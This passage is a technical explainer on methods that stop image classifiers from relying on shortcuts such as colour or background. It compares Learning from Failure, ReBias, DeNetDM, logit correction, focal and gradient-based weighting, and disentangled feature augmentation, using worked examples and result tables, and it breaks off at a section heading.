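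The test accuracies also can't show whether f_B has memorised its conflicting training images. LfF uses the losses on those training images, which can be low even when the network fails on new conflicting images, as happened on Waterbirds and CelebA. GCE delays this memorisation but may not prevent it. Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusing DeBias* that auxiliary networks tend to memorise conflicting samples within very few epochs. BiasEnsemble, a method developed after LfF, builds on the finding that GCE alone leaves f_B imperfectly biased.

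### Limiting what the network can see

Researchers had built biased networks before LfF, mostly by withholding information from them. In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, models often rely on the wording of the question. Two earlier methods, RUBi and LearnedMixin, therefore use a biased model that receives only the question. Similarly, for tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in the sentences but not their order, can serve as the biased network. This approach works if the developer can identify the part of the input that contains the shortcut and separate it from the rest.

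Image shortcuts are harder to separate because texture and shape occupy the same pixels. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReBias, which restricts the network instead of the input. Its biased networks have small receptive fields, so each unit in the last feature layer responds to only a small patch of the image. Such a network can recognise fur or water but not the outline of an animal.

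Bahng and colleagues write that an ideal family of biased networks could capture every form of the bias ("recall"), while its members would capture nothing else about the target ("precision"). They acknowledge that real families satisfy both conditions only imperfectly.

ReBias doesn't weight samples. It trains the main network f to fit the labels while making its features statistically independent of those of a biased network g. The measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, with the kernels they use, is zero only if two quantities are independent. The objective is

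min over f of { L(f) + λ · max over g of [HSIC(f, g) − λ_g · L(g)] },

where L is the classification loss and both constants are 1. The two networks take turns. g learns to fit the labels and to resemble f as closely as its small receptive field allows, and f learns to fit the labels in a way that g can't imitate.

The Biased MNIST dataset colours the background of each digit. The main network has filters of 7 × 7 pixels, and the biased network has the same structure with single-pixel filters, so it can't detect strokes. When 99% to 99.9% of the training images had the background colour paired with their digit, the biased network scored 100% on test images with the same bias and 10.0% on unbiased ones, as a classifier that uses only colour would.

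The results on photographs are less clear. For nine classes from ImageNet, Bahng and colleagues used BagNet18, whose receptive field is 43 pixels wide, as the biased network. The main network was a ResNet18 with a receptive field 435 pixels wide. They had no texture labels, so they automatically clustered the images by texture and averaged accuracy over the combinations of cluster and class. The BagNet scored 67.7% on ordinary test images and 65.9% by this measure. The ResNet scored 90.8% and 88.8%.

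The two networks lost almost the same amount, so by this measure the deliberately biased network depends on texture no more than the ordinary one. Either the clusters are a poor measure of texture bias, or small patches contain much real evidence about the class. In the second case the precision condition fails, and a BagNet used as f_B in LfF would have low losses on many conflicting images. ReBias still raised the ResNet's score on the texture measure from 88.8% to 90.5%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that such networks often misclassify, from 24.9% to 29.6%.

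They applied the same idea to video. A network that processes single frames can't detect motion, so it has to recognise an action from the scene or the objects in it. On ordinary clips of ten actions, the single-frame network reached 50.7% accuracy, against 54.5% for a network that processes several frames together. On clips of mime artists performing without props or scenery, the single-frame network scored 18.4% and the multi-frame network 18.9%. The multi-frame network had evidently relied mainly on static cues too, although it could have used motion.

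For all of these designs, the developer must know what kind of shortcut to expect, since small receptive fields suit texture and single frames suit scenery. The restricted network doesn't have to learn the shortcut first, because it can't learn much else. LfF's f_B, by contrast, can learn any shortcut, but only if that shortcut is easier to learn than the target.

### Stopping early

The simplest alternative to GCE uses the same premise. Since the gap between the losses on aligned and conflicting images is largest early in training, a developer can train an ordinary network only briefly. *Just Train Twice* does this and takes the conflicting images to be the ones that the network still misclassifies.

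A recent example is *Bias In, Bias Out?*, whose method, BISE, looks for an unbiased subnetwork inside an ordinarily trained one. BISE normally needs labels for the shortcut. For CelebA without such labels, the paper trains a second network of the same architecture for one epoch and uses its prediction for each image in place of the missing label. The resulting subnetworks clearly outperform the ordinary network on the unbiased test set, and the paper describes them as competitive with LfF. However, the figures come from the three best seeds, so they probably overstate the method's performance.

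Early stopping relies on the network learning the shortcut first and on the developer knowing when to stop. A network stopped too early hasn't learned the shortcut and misclassifies aligned images too, while one stopped too late has fitted the conflicting images. Ciranni and colleagues point out that *Just Train Twice* needs its labelled validation set to choose the stopping point, and they describe one-epoch training as tailored to particular datasets. GCE is less sensitive to timing because it still gives the conflicting images little weight after the network has learned the shortcut.

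### Using depth

Bahng and colleagues make the biased network less capable than the main one by giving it a small receptive field. *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) makes it deeper. The two choices are compatible, because a small receptive field limits which features the network can detect, while depth affects which of those features are still present in the last layer.

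Their argument is based on rank, roughly the number of independent directions a feature takes up in the network's internal representation. They derive a bound on the probability that a feature of rank r is still present at depth d, which is proportional to r^(−d). Features of higher rank therefore fade faster. For example, the bounds for ranks 2 and 3 differ by a factor of 3.4 at depth three and 7.6 at depth five. If colour has a lower rank than shape, a deep network should rely on colour more strongly than a shallow one. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that shortcut bias grows with depth.

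The derivation assumes that the competing features are equally informative about the label. This is only approximately true on Colored MNIST, because the digit is a slightly more reliable cue than the color.

DeNetDM trains a deep and a shallow branch together with ordinary cross-entropy, adding their features and passing the sum to one shared output layer. When the deep branch has learned colour, the sum classifies the aligned images correctly, so most of the remaining loss comes from the conflicting images. The shallow branch can reduce this loss by learning shapes. In a second stage, a new network of any chosen architecture trains alongside the frozen deep branch and also learns to imitate the shallow branch.

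The table shows how well the branches separated the two attributes after the first stage, averaged over five runs with 1% conflicting images.

| Dataset | Branch | Accuracy on aligned images | Accuracy on conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Deep (5 layers) | 99.92% | 1.92% |
| Colored MNIST | Shallow (3 layers) | 88.25% | 83.17% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Deep (ResNet-20) | 99.34% | 3.0% |
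| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Shallow (3 layers) | 76.72% | 38.52% |

The deep branch comes close to using only the shortcut. With two five-layer branches on Colored MNIST, the separation became unreliable. One branch averaged 44.94% accuracy on conflicting images with a standard deviation of 22 points, because which branch learned the digits varied from run to run. The number of parameters mattered much less than depth. The deep branch relied on the shortcut whether it had more, fewer or about as many parameters as the shallow one.

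The choice of depths strongly affects the result. On Colored MNIST, depths of four and eight gave 91.19% accuracy on conflicting images, while six and eight gave 69.55%. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tuned the branches on a small validation set with bias labels, so their method avoids those labels only in training. The method also assumes that the shortcut has a lower rank than the target, which is plausible when the shortcut is colour and the target is shape, but hard to check when nobody has identified the shortcut.

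### Training on synthetic images

All the methods so far, except those that restrict the input or the network, have to stop f_B from learning too much from real conflicting images. Ciranni and colleagues remove those images from its training altogether. They train a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, to produce images of a requested class. If at least 95% of the training images in a class show the shortcut, they expect most of the generated images to show it too.

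They generate 1,000 images per class and train a classifier on them with ordinary cross-entropy. This classifier trains on no real images, so it can't memorise the conflicting ones. They then freeze it, compute its loss on each real image and use that loss in place of f_B's in the LfF weighting rule.

On Waterbirds, this version of LfF reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.56%, compared with the 78.00% listed for the original LfF. This suggests that a better f_B improves LfF considerably, although the baseline figures come from other papers and the training set-ups may differ in other ways.

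Ciranni and colleagues also report that their classifier separates aligned from conflicting training images with 89% accuracy on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age is the target and gender the shortcut. If these figures are shares of all training images, they are not very informative, because labeling every image as aligned would score about 95% on Waterbirds and 99.5% on BFFHQ.

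Synthetic data solves the problem of memorisation, but the method still depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the target. In a synthetic image of a waterbird on water, either the bird or the background predicts the label. If the bird were easier to learn, the classifier would learn the bird and have low losses on real waterbirds photographed on land.

The diffusion model is also slow to train. It took about 14 hours on the 19,200 images of BFFHQ, at a reduced resolution of 64 × 64 pixels, and Ciranni and colleagues warn that image quality may fall when the training set is very small.

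Using generated images also assumes that they are at least as biased as the real ones. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that this depends on the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into an image. Changing the sampler's settings could amplify or reduce the bias without any change to the trained model. Ciranni and colleagues varied one such setting, the strength with which the class label guides generation, and found only a limited effect on Waterbirds. They also had two people check each synthetic image for the bias, which a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is could not do.

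## Weighting samples by relative difficulty

The biased network's errors are useful only if they change how f_D trains. In LfF they do so through a weight on each image, which Nam and colleagues call the relative difficulty score:

W(x) = CE(f_B(x), y) / [CE(f_B(x), y) + CE(f_D(x), y)]

Here x is the image and y its label. The weight is f_B's share of the two networks' combined loss, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when f_B does much worse on the image than f_D, close to 0 when f_B does much better, and 0.5 when they do equally well. Nam and colleagues designed the formula without a constant to tune, to minimize the human knowledge the method needs.

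### One training step

LfF starts with two networks of the same architecture and repeats these operations until training ends:

1. Draw a mini-batch of training images.
2. Update f_B with one gradient step on the GCE loss, counting every image equally.
3. Compute both networks' cross-entropy on each image, and from these the weight W.
4. Update f_D with one gradient step on its cross-entropy, multiplied image by image by W.

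Influence runs only from f_B to f_D, because f_B trains exactly as it would alone.

Although f_B trains on GCE, the weight uses its cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, GCE can't exceed 1.43, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. When f_B gives an image's labeled class a probability of 0.02, GCE is 1.34 and cross-entropy is 3.91. Cross-entropy therefore makes f_B's failures stand out more in the weight.

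### A worked example

The 99% version of Colored MNIST has 59,400 aligned and 600 conflicting images. Suppose that, partway through training, f_B relies on colour while f_D has started to learn shapes. The probabilities in the table are invented but plausible, and for simplicity they are the same for all images of the same kind.

| | Aligned images | Conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 59,400 | 600 |
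| f_B's probability for the correct digit | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| f_D's probability for the correct digit | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| f_B's cross-entropy | 0.010 | 3.912 |
| f_D's cross-entropy | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| Weight W | 0.019 | 0.765 |
| f_D's total loss without weights | 30,343 | 722 |
| f_D's total loss with weights | 585 | 552 |

The weights raise the conflicting images' share of f_D's loss from about 2% to about 49%. Neither network has seen a colour label.

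The share of the gradient is slightly different, because an image's influence on f_D is W(1 − p), where p is f_D's probability for the correct digit. By that measure, the conflicting images' share rises from 1.7% to 41%. The total gradient also shrinks about thirtyfold, since most images have tiny weights. As with GCE, Adam largely compensates for this, but a developer using plain SGD might need a higher learning rate.

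### How the weight changes during training

At the start both networks give every class about the same probability, so every weight is about 0.5 and f_D trains much like an ordinary network. Both networks soon learn colour. If both reach the colour-only rule described earlier, their losses are still equal and the weights are still 0.5, but their next updates differ. GCE keeps f_B training mainly on the aligned images, while cross-entropy gives the conflicting images almost as much influence on f_D as the aligned ones, so f_D begins to learn shapes.

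The difference then reinforces itself. As f_D improves on the conflicting images, its loss on them falls below f_B's and their weights rise. As f_D relies less on colour, its loss on the aligned images exceeds f_B's and their weights fall, so those images do less to make it rely on colour again.

The weight on a conflicting image approaches 1 as f_D fits it. If f_B gives the correct class a probability of 0.02, the weight is 0.97 when f_D gives that class 0.9, and 0.997 when f_D gives it 0.99. By then the weight hardly matters, because f_D's loss on the image is only 0.01. If f_D also reaches 0.99 on the aligned images, their weights return to 0.5, but their weighted loss is only 0.005 each.

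One property of the formula looks wrong at first. A higher f_D loss makes the denominator larger and so lowers the weight, as if f_D should spend less effort on the images it finds hard. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues point out that training multiplies the weight by f_D's loss, which offsets this. Writing B and D for the two losses, the weighted loss is

W · D = BD / (B + D).

The weighted loss is half the harmonic mean of B and D, the losses of f_B and f_D. It rises with D but never exceeds the smaller of the two, so an image contributes much to f_D's training only if both losses are high. An aligned image on which f_B's loss is 0.01 can add at most 0.01, however high f_D's loss is.

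When f_B gives the correct class of an aligned image a probability of 0.99, the image's influence on f_D is W(1 − p), where p is f_D's probability for that class. This influence is 0.008 when p is 0.6 and 0.004 when p is 0.1, because the rise in 1 − p only partly offsets the fall in W. The correction therefore weakens as the error grows, which helps f_D stop relying on colour but does little to stop it from getting aligned images wrong.

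The reported accuracies suggest that this happens. In the 99% experiment, LfF scored 74.01% on the unbiased test set and 74.19% on its conflicting part, which implies about 72% on the aligned part, where ordinary training gets practically every image right. On the first version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, the same arithmetic gives aligned accuracies of about 58% for LfF and 99% for ordinary training. A reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper noticed the low accuracy on aligned CIFAR images and asked whether it was necessary for doing well on the conflicting ones. Some loss is inevitable, because a network that stops using colour loses a cue that was always right on aligned images. But an aligned image is also a good example of its digit's shape, and LfF makes little use of 59,400 such examples.

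### Steadying the weight

When both losses are small, tiny changes in either one change the weight a lot. If f_D gives an image's labeled class a probability of 0.99, the weight is 0.5 when f_B also gives it 0.99, but 0.09 when f_B gives it 0.999. Nam and colleagues therefore replace each loss in the formula with its exponential moving average, using a decay of 0.7. Under the usual convention, the new average is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the current loss.

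Each image comes up once per pass through the data, so the average covers several passes. This probably also protects LfF if f_B suddenly memorises a conflicting image. If the loss on that image dropped from 3.9 to zero, the average would still be about 0.7 after five passes.

Before computing the weight, LfF also divides each network's loss on an image by that network's highest loss in the image's class. Nam and colleagues' paper does not mention this step, but Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Signal is Harder to Learn than Bias*. A developer who implemented the method from the original paper alone would get different weights.

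If the highest losses in the class of sevens are 6.9 for f_B and 2.3 for f_D, the division has the same effect as multiplying D by three in the original formula. In the worked example, the aligned weight then falls from 0.019 to 0.0065 and the conflicting weight from 0.76 to 0.52. Because the aligned weight falls by a larger proportion, the conflicting images' share of the loss rises from 49% to 66% if the other classes behave the same way.

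Normalised weights also need not approach 1 as f_D fits the bias-conflicting images, because the formula divides f_D's loss on each image by its largest loss in the class, which falls too. Each maximum comes from a single image, so one odd or mislabelled image can shift the weights of its whole class.

It also matters whether the gradient passes through W. In Nam and colleagues' pseudocode, W is inside the expression that f_D's step differentiates. Taken literally, this would make each image's effective weight W² instead of W, because the derivative of BD/(B + D) with respect to D is B²/(B + D)². The conflicting images' share of the gradient in the worked example would then be 97% instead of 41%. Reweighting normally treats the weight as a constant, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues state that they do this in their method.

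### Correcting the scores instead of the weights

Several earlier methods also pair a biased network with the main one, but use its output differently. RUBi, a method for visual question answering, turns the biased network's scores into a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the main network's scores by it during training. For a seven in the usual green, the mask favours "seven", so the loss is already low and the image has little effect on training, but for a seven in the threes' colour, the mask suppresses "seven" and the loss is high. The mask is removed after training.

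In response to a reviewer's question, Nam and colleagues tested LfF with RUBi's rule in place of its relative-difficulty weights. On Colored MNIST at the 99% bias level, accuracy on the unbiased test set was 52.41% with RUBi's rule, compared with 74.01% with relative difficulty and 50.34% with ordinary training. At the other three bias levels, RUBi's rule gained between 0.6 and 2.6 points over ordinary training. Nam and colleagues concluded that reweighting or resampling is generally more effective than manipulating predictions directly.

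That is a broad conclusion from one rule on one dataset, and results on Biased MNIST, which has coloured backgrounds, suggest the opposite. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce Bahng and colleagues' comparison, in which the biased network could use only single pixels. The comparison includes LearnedMixin, which adds the logarithms of the two networks' probabilities and trains the sum to predict the label. A learned factor sets the biased network's weight in the sum for each example.

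| Aligned share of training images | Ordinary training | RUBi | LearnedMixin | LearnedMixin on a test set as biased as the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.1% | 93.6% | 88.3% | 33.6% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 90.4% | 78.2% | 17.5% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 43.0% | 50.2% | 6.7% |
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 2.9% |

The middle columns give accuracy on unbiased test images. RUBi's rule raised accuracy by eighteen points at 99.5%, so it can work well, at least when the biased network gets only colour as input.

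In the last column, LearnedMixin classified most aligned images wrongly, although ordinary training got 100% of them right. This is probably because f_B's prediction identifies the correct digit on an aligned image during training. The main network can then score that digit too low without penalty, and the error appears only when f_B's prediction is removed. On the video task, RUBi and LearnedMixin both did worse than ordinary training, scoring 13.4% and 11.4% on the mime clips against 18.9%.

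The reviewer called LearnedMixin simpler yet effective and wished that Nam and colleagues had also tested it. The table only partly supports that description.

### Logit correction

A later method gives the correction of scores a firmer basis. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, keep LfF's GCE-trained f_B but give every image the same weight. They start from the quantity they want to maximise, which is unbiased accuracy. For an image with bias attribute a, they show that the best prediction under this measure is the label y with the highest value of

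P(y | a, x) / P(y, a),

where P(y, a) is the share of training images with that combination. Dividing by it removes the advantage that common combinations get from being common. To train a network that does this, they add ln P(y, a) to its score for each label y before computing cross-entropy, and leave the term out at test time.

On the 99% version of Colored MNIST, each matching pair of digit and colour makes up 9.9% of the images and each mismatched pair about 0.011%. A matching pair is therefore 891 times as common as a mismatched one, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 6.8. If a network scores all ten digits equally, adding the correction gives it the same losses as the colour-only rule, which are 0.01 on a seven in its usual green and 6.8 on a seven in the threes' colour.

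The correction already accounts for everything that colour predicts, so f_D can reduce the loss further only by learning something else. To classify the seven with the atypical colour correctly during training, f_D must score "seven" at least 6.8 higher than "three".

Liu and colleagues argue that reweighting fails to produce this margin. Gradient descent learns the easy shortcut early and is slow to unlearn it, which they call statistical skew. A trained network also tends to separate rare and common groups by the same margin, although a robust classifier needs a much larger margin on the rare groups. They call this geometric skew and argue that upweighting addresses only the statistical skew. The worked example partly supports them, because once f_D gives a conflicting image's correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss is only 0.01 even with a weight of 1, which does almost nothing to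 increase the margin further.

Logit correction needs an estimate of each image's bias attribute. Liu and colleagues treat f_B's predicted digit as the colour, on the assumption that f_B relies only on colour, and estimate P(y, a) with a moving average over batches. This works well when each label matches one attribute value and each value matches one label. When several labels share a value, the developer has to know which labels they are, whereas relative difficulty needs no such mapping. The proof for logit correction also assumes that each image has exactly one attribute value, which isn't true of a photograph with both land and water in the background.

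Liu and colleagues report improvements over the best earlier methods of 6.03% on Colored MNIST and 4.61% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 when only 0.5% of images are conflicting. They also blend images to create more examples of rare combinations, so the correction alone may give a smaller improvement. The results still weaken the claim that changing the scores works less well than reweighting.

### Whether the weight needs both networks

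Another reviewer asked why LfF needs two networks, since an ordinary network's own confidence already separates easy images from hard ones and could supply the weights. The reviewer also asked why Nam and colleagues didn't use focal loss, which weights images this way by multiplying each image's cross-entropy by (1 − p)^q. Here p is the network's probability for the correct class, and q is a constant that sets how strongly the loss emphasises hard images.

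A single network could raise the weight of conflicting images this way after it had learned colour, but only until it fitted them, since their losses would then be as low as those of the other images. Training would also not push it to stop using colour, because the aligned images it classified confidently would add almost no loss. If a separate f_B stays biased, its losses can still be used to identify which images the shortcut explains, even after f_D has learned the rest. In Nam and colleagues' test with a CE-trained f_B, LfF gained nothing on Colored MNIST when f_B behaved much like f_D, which fits this reasoning.

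The reviewer's second suggestion turned out to be useful. Vandenhirtz and colleagues keep both networks but use the focal-loss factor as f_D's weight, computed from f_B:

W(x) = (1 − p_B)^q,

where p_B is f_B's probability for the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. f_D's loss plays no part, so its errors can't lower the weight. The weight also stays between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with p_B. They introduced it to avoid the moving average and the class-wise normalisation, which they consider distortions of the weight.

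They compared the two weights within their own method, SiH, which adds a decoder that reconstructs the image and helps show what the shortcut is. On Colored MNIST with 1% conflicting images, unbiased accuracy was 80.03% with the focal weight and 74.22% with relative difficulty. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it was 35.17% and 31.64%. Across six levels of bias on each dataset, the focal weight had the higher mean accuracy in eleven of twelve cases and a smaller spread between runs in eleven.

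This is good evidence that the weight doesn't need f_D's loss, though only within an architecture that LfF doesn't use. The original LfF did better than SiH on Corrupted CIFAR-10 when conflicting images were rare. With 1% conflicting images, it scored 39.39% against SiH's 35.17%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the decoder.

The focal weight is also easier to adapt. In speech emotion recognition, one recording can carry several emotions, so a single weight per sample is crude. *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of methods for reducing gender bias in this task, gives each emotion its own factor, computed from the biased network's output for that emotion.

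A rule that uses only the biased model's output still has to compare that output with the label. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) concerns the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Its biased model sees only the second sentence, and each example gets the weight

1 / (confidence^λ + ε),

divided by the average weight, where λ sets the strength and ε prevents division by zero. Despite the name, which usually refers to combining two models' probabilities as LearnedMixin does, this is a reweighting rule. It costs almost nothing, because the biased model processes each example only once to produce the weight. Training on the full dataset took about three hours with or without it.

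The rule's usefulness depends on what "confidence" means. If it is the probability of the correct label, the rule resembles the focal weight. If it is the probability of the biased model's top answer, examples that the model gets confidently wrong receive the same small weight as those it gets confidently right, even though LfF relies most on the confidently wrong ones.

### Fixed weights and other signals

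*Just Train Twice* uses a simpler rule. After the first network's brief training, every image it misclassified gets the same large weight, and all others get a weight of 1. An image just on the wrong side of the decision boundary counts as much as one whose correct class got a probability of 0.001. The weights don't change while the second network trains, and the developer has to choose the larger one. In the worked example, a weight of 42 would divide the loss evenly between aligned and conflicting images, but it would take a weight of 99 to offset the smaller number of conflicting images.

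Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient*, use gradients instead of losses. They train f_B with GCE, then compute the length of each image's cross-entropy gradient in the last layer's weights. This length depends on both the error in the output probabilities and the features that enter the layer, because the gradient is their product. They then train f_D, starting from f_B's weights, on batches that sample each image with probability proportional to its gradient length.

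If the features have the same length for all images, only the error matters. In the worked example, the error has a length of about 0.011 for an aligned image. For a conflicting image, its length is about 1.39 if f_B gives the rest of its probability to the digit paired with the colour. The table compares the rules on the same example.

| Rule | Weight of an aligned image | Weight of a conflicting image | Ratio | Conflicting share of f_D's loss |
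|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Relative difficulty, without normalisation | 0.019 | 0.76 | 40 | 49% |
| Focal weight, q = 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.99 | 25 | 37% |
| Focal weight, q = 1 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 98 | 70% |
| *Just Train Twice*, with a weight of 42 | 1 | 42 | 42 | 50% |
| Gradient length | 0.011 | 1.39 | 131 | 76% |

The rules differ by a factor of about five in how strongly they favour conflicting images, and the choice of q alone changes the focal weight's ratio fourfold. The theory behind the rules rarely determines which ratio is right, and Liu and colleagues note that there has been surprisingly little discussion of how to set the weights optimally.

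Ahn and colleagues compared the accuracy of their method, LfF and *Just Train Twice* on unbiased test images. When 1% of the training images conflicted with the shortcut, their method reached 98.35% on Colored MNIST, against 96.88% for LfF and 95.07% for *Just Train Twice*. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it reached 42.02%, against 33.33% for LfF and 33.62% for *Just Train Twice*. The difference was largest on a dataset they built with seven shortcuts, including the colour of the digit and the shapes and colours of other objects. When each shortcut conflicted with the label in 10% of the training images, their method reached 61.38%, against 19.18% for LfF and 25.23% for ordinary training.

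These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the gradient lengths, because the method also samples images instead of weighting them and starts f_D from f_B's parameters. Ahn and colleagues' ordinary network already scored 79.13% on Colored MNIST, compared with 50.34% for Nam and colleagues' network. Ahn and colleagues used a convolutional network and randomly altered the colours of the training images, which directly weakens a colour shortcut.

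*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) derives its weights from optimal transport instead of ranking images by loss. Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as efficiently as possible. The calculation assigns each image a number, called a potential, and images with lower potentials within their class get larger weights. With the average weight set to 1, the two conflicting groups in Waterbirds received mean weights of 6.32 and 10.19. These weights are still moderate, since the 56 waterbirds on land would need a mean of about 21 to carry a quarter of the total weight.

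The weights also vary within the aligned groups. A waterbird in front of a mixture of land and water gets a larger weight than one on open water, which suits a dataset where the shortcut is present to varying degrees. Relative difficulty can also distinguish these cases if f_B is less confident about mixed backgrounds, but the fixed weight in *Just Train Twice* can't.

Weighting does not add new images, however. With Ahn and colleagues' sampling, the 600 conflicting images in the worked example would make up about 57% of all draws. Each would appear about 57 times in 60,000 draws, so f_D could memorise them. Ahn and colleagues therefore randomly rotate the images and change their colours, citing the argument from the 2021 paper on DFA that oversampling conflicting images fails when they lack variety.

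## Creating new counterexamples by swapping features

Training f_D on a thick, upright seven in the wrong colour does little to prepare it for a thin, slanted one, however heavily the first is weighted. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters and proposed DFA, which builds new conflicting samples from the aligned ones.

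### A few images often, or many images rarely

The experiment used two versions of Colored MNIST with 55,000 images each, one with 491 conflicting images (about 1%) and the other with 2,449 (about 5%). Kim and colleagues drew conflicting images from one of these pools and separately fixed how many went into each batch of 256. They did the same on Corrupted CIFAR-10, with pools of 442 and 2,242. The experiment tests an idea but isn't a usable method, because controlling the share of conflicting images requires knowing which ones they are.

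The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images. The first row is for an ordinary network trained on the 1% version and comes from the paper's main comparison.

| Pool of conflicting images | Conflicting images per batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% of the dataset | 2 or 3 (ordinary training) | 52.09% | 25.82% |
| About 1% of the dataset | 128 | 67.19% | 33.08% |
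| About 5% of the dataset | 2 | 77.97% | 36.66% |
| About 5% of the dataset | 128 | 83.77% | 46.99% |

Two conflicting images per batch from the large pool worked better than 128 per batch from the small one. With 128 per batch, each image in the small pool appears about once every four batches, roughly 320 times as often as an image in the large pool with two per batch, so the network has many chances to memorise it. The gap on Colored MNIST is about eleven points, though the 77.97% result has a standard deviation of six points over three runs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the gap is smaller, but the results vary less between runs.

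Kim and colleagues conclude that diversity, meaning variation in how a class appears, such as the thickness or slant of a digit, matters more than the sampling rate. However, they varied the number of images rather than their diversity, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Oversampling also helped on Colored MNIST, by 15 points in the small pool and 6 in the large one.

A developer usually can't collect more conflicting images. But the 54,509 aligned images in the 1% version already show thick, thin and slanted digits of every class, always in the class's usual colour. DFA tries to separate each digit's shape from its colour inside the network.

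### Two encoders and a swap

DFA keeps LfF's pair of networks but splits each one into an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers (a vector), and a classifier, which turns a vector into class scores. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder E_i turns the image into a vector z_i, which should hold the target attribute. The encoder E_b turns the same image into z_b, which should hold the shortcut.
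2. DFA joins the two vectors end to end into z = [z_i; z_b]. On Colored MNIST, z has 32 numbers.
3. Two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, each take the whole of z and predict the label.
4. The encoders and classifiers update on the loss

L_dis = W · CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis · GCE(C_b(z), y).

Here W is the relative difficulty, with C_b in place of f_B and C_i in place of f_D, and λ_dis is a constant. Each classifier's loss updates only its own encoder, E_i for C_i and E_b for C_b. So although C_i takes z_b as input, training can't change z_b to suit C_i. Without these stopped gradients, both encoders would learn from both losses, and there would be less to make them differ.

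Nothing in L_dis stops C_i from relying on z_b, apart from the small weights on aligned images. The swap attacks this reliance directly. DFA shuffles the z_b vectors at random within the batch, so that each z_i is joined to the shortcut vector z̃_b of another image, and computes

L_swap = W · CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_swap_b · GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ),

where z_swap = [z_i; z̃_b] and ỹ is the label of the image that supplied z̃_b. The total loss is L_dis + λ_swap · L_swap.

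Suppose that zeros in the training set are usually red and ones usually green, that a batch contains a red 0 and a green 1, and that the encoders already separate shape from colour. Before the swap, the two vectors are [zero; red], with label 0 for both classifiers, and [one; green], with label 1 for both. Either half is enough to predict the label. After the swap, the vectors are [zero; green] and [one; red]. C_i now has to answer 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which it can do only from the shape half. C_b has to answer 1 and 0, which it can do only from the colour half.

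The green zero exists only as 32 numbers, never as an image. With ten classes, about nine in ten swaps pair a digit with a colour other than its usual one. In the 1% version, swapping therefore raises the number of counterexamples in a batch of 256 from two or three to about 230, and most of their shapes come from aligned images.

Each of these counterexamples has little weight in L_swap, however, because W is the weight of the image that supplied z_i. A vector built on a red zero, for example, keeps the small weight of an ordinary red zero. With the weights from the worked example above (0.019 for aligned and 0.765 for conflicting images), the aligned images would still carry about 70% of the total weight because there are so many of them.

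DFA adds L_swap only after 10,000 iterations, because early in training z_b may still contain part of the shape and z_i part of the colour. Swapping then would combine the zero with a vector that partly encodes the shape of a one, under the label 0. Kim and colleagues call such features noisy samples. DFA uses the same delay for every dataset. It amounts to about 47 passes through Colored MNIST, 33 through BFFHQ and 360 through BAR, a set of 1,761 photographs of people in action.

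DFA sets λ_swap to 1 on Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5 on BAR and 0.1 on BFFHQ, so it needs some of the tuning that Nam and colleagues wanted LfF to avoid. It also keeps both encoders in the finished classifier, because C_i takes their joined vector as input, whereas LfF discards f_B.

### What each step adds

Kim and colleagues trained DFA with its parts added one at a time. Conflicting images make up 0.5% of the BFFHQ training set and 1% of each of the others.

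| Parts in use | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BAR | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.09% | 25.82% | 35.32% | 56.87% |
| Two encoders with L_dis | 74.03% | 27.73% | 51.79% | 59.40% |
| Swapping from the start | 72.29% | 32.81% | 49.97% | 61.27% |
| Swapping after 10,000 iterations | 81.73% | 36.49% | 52.31% | 63.87% |

(Some copies of this table print 52.31% for Corrupted CIFAR-10, but that is the BAR figure.)

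On Colored MNIST, the two encoders and the weighted loss account for 22 of the 30 points gained. Swapping from the start lowers accuracy slightly, by less than the variation between runs, but starting the swaps later raises it by almost eight points over no swapping. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from swapping, which adds nearly nine points, while the encoders add two. On BAR, swapping adds half a point, which is within the noise.

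The second row, two encoders without swapping, is close to LfF in design but not in results. In the same paper, LfF scored 61.89% on Colored MNIST, well below the two encoders. It scored 33.07% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, five points above them, and 62.2% on BFFHQ, about three points above. On the latter two datasets, part of the gain from swapping therefore recovers accuracy that the two-encoder design had lost relative to LfF.

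### Do the two vectors really separate?

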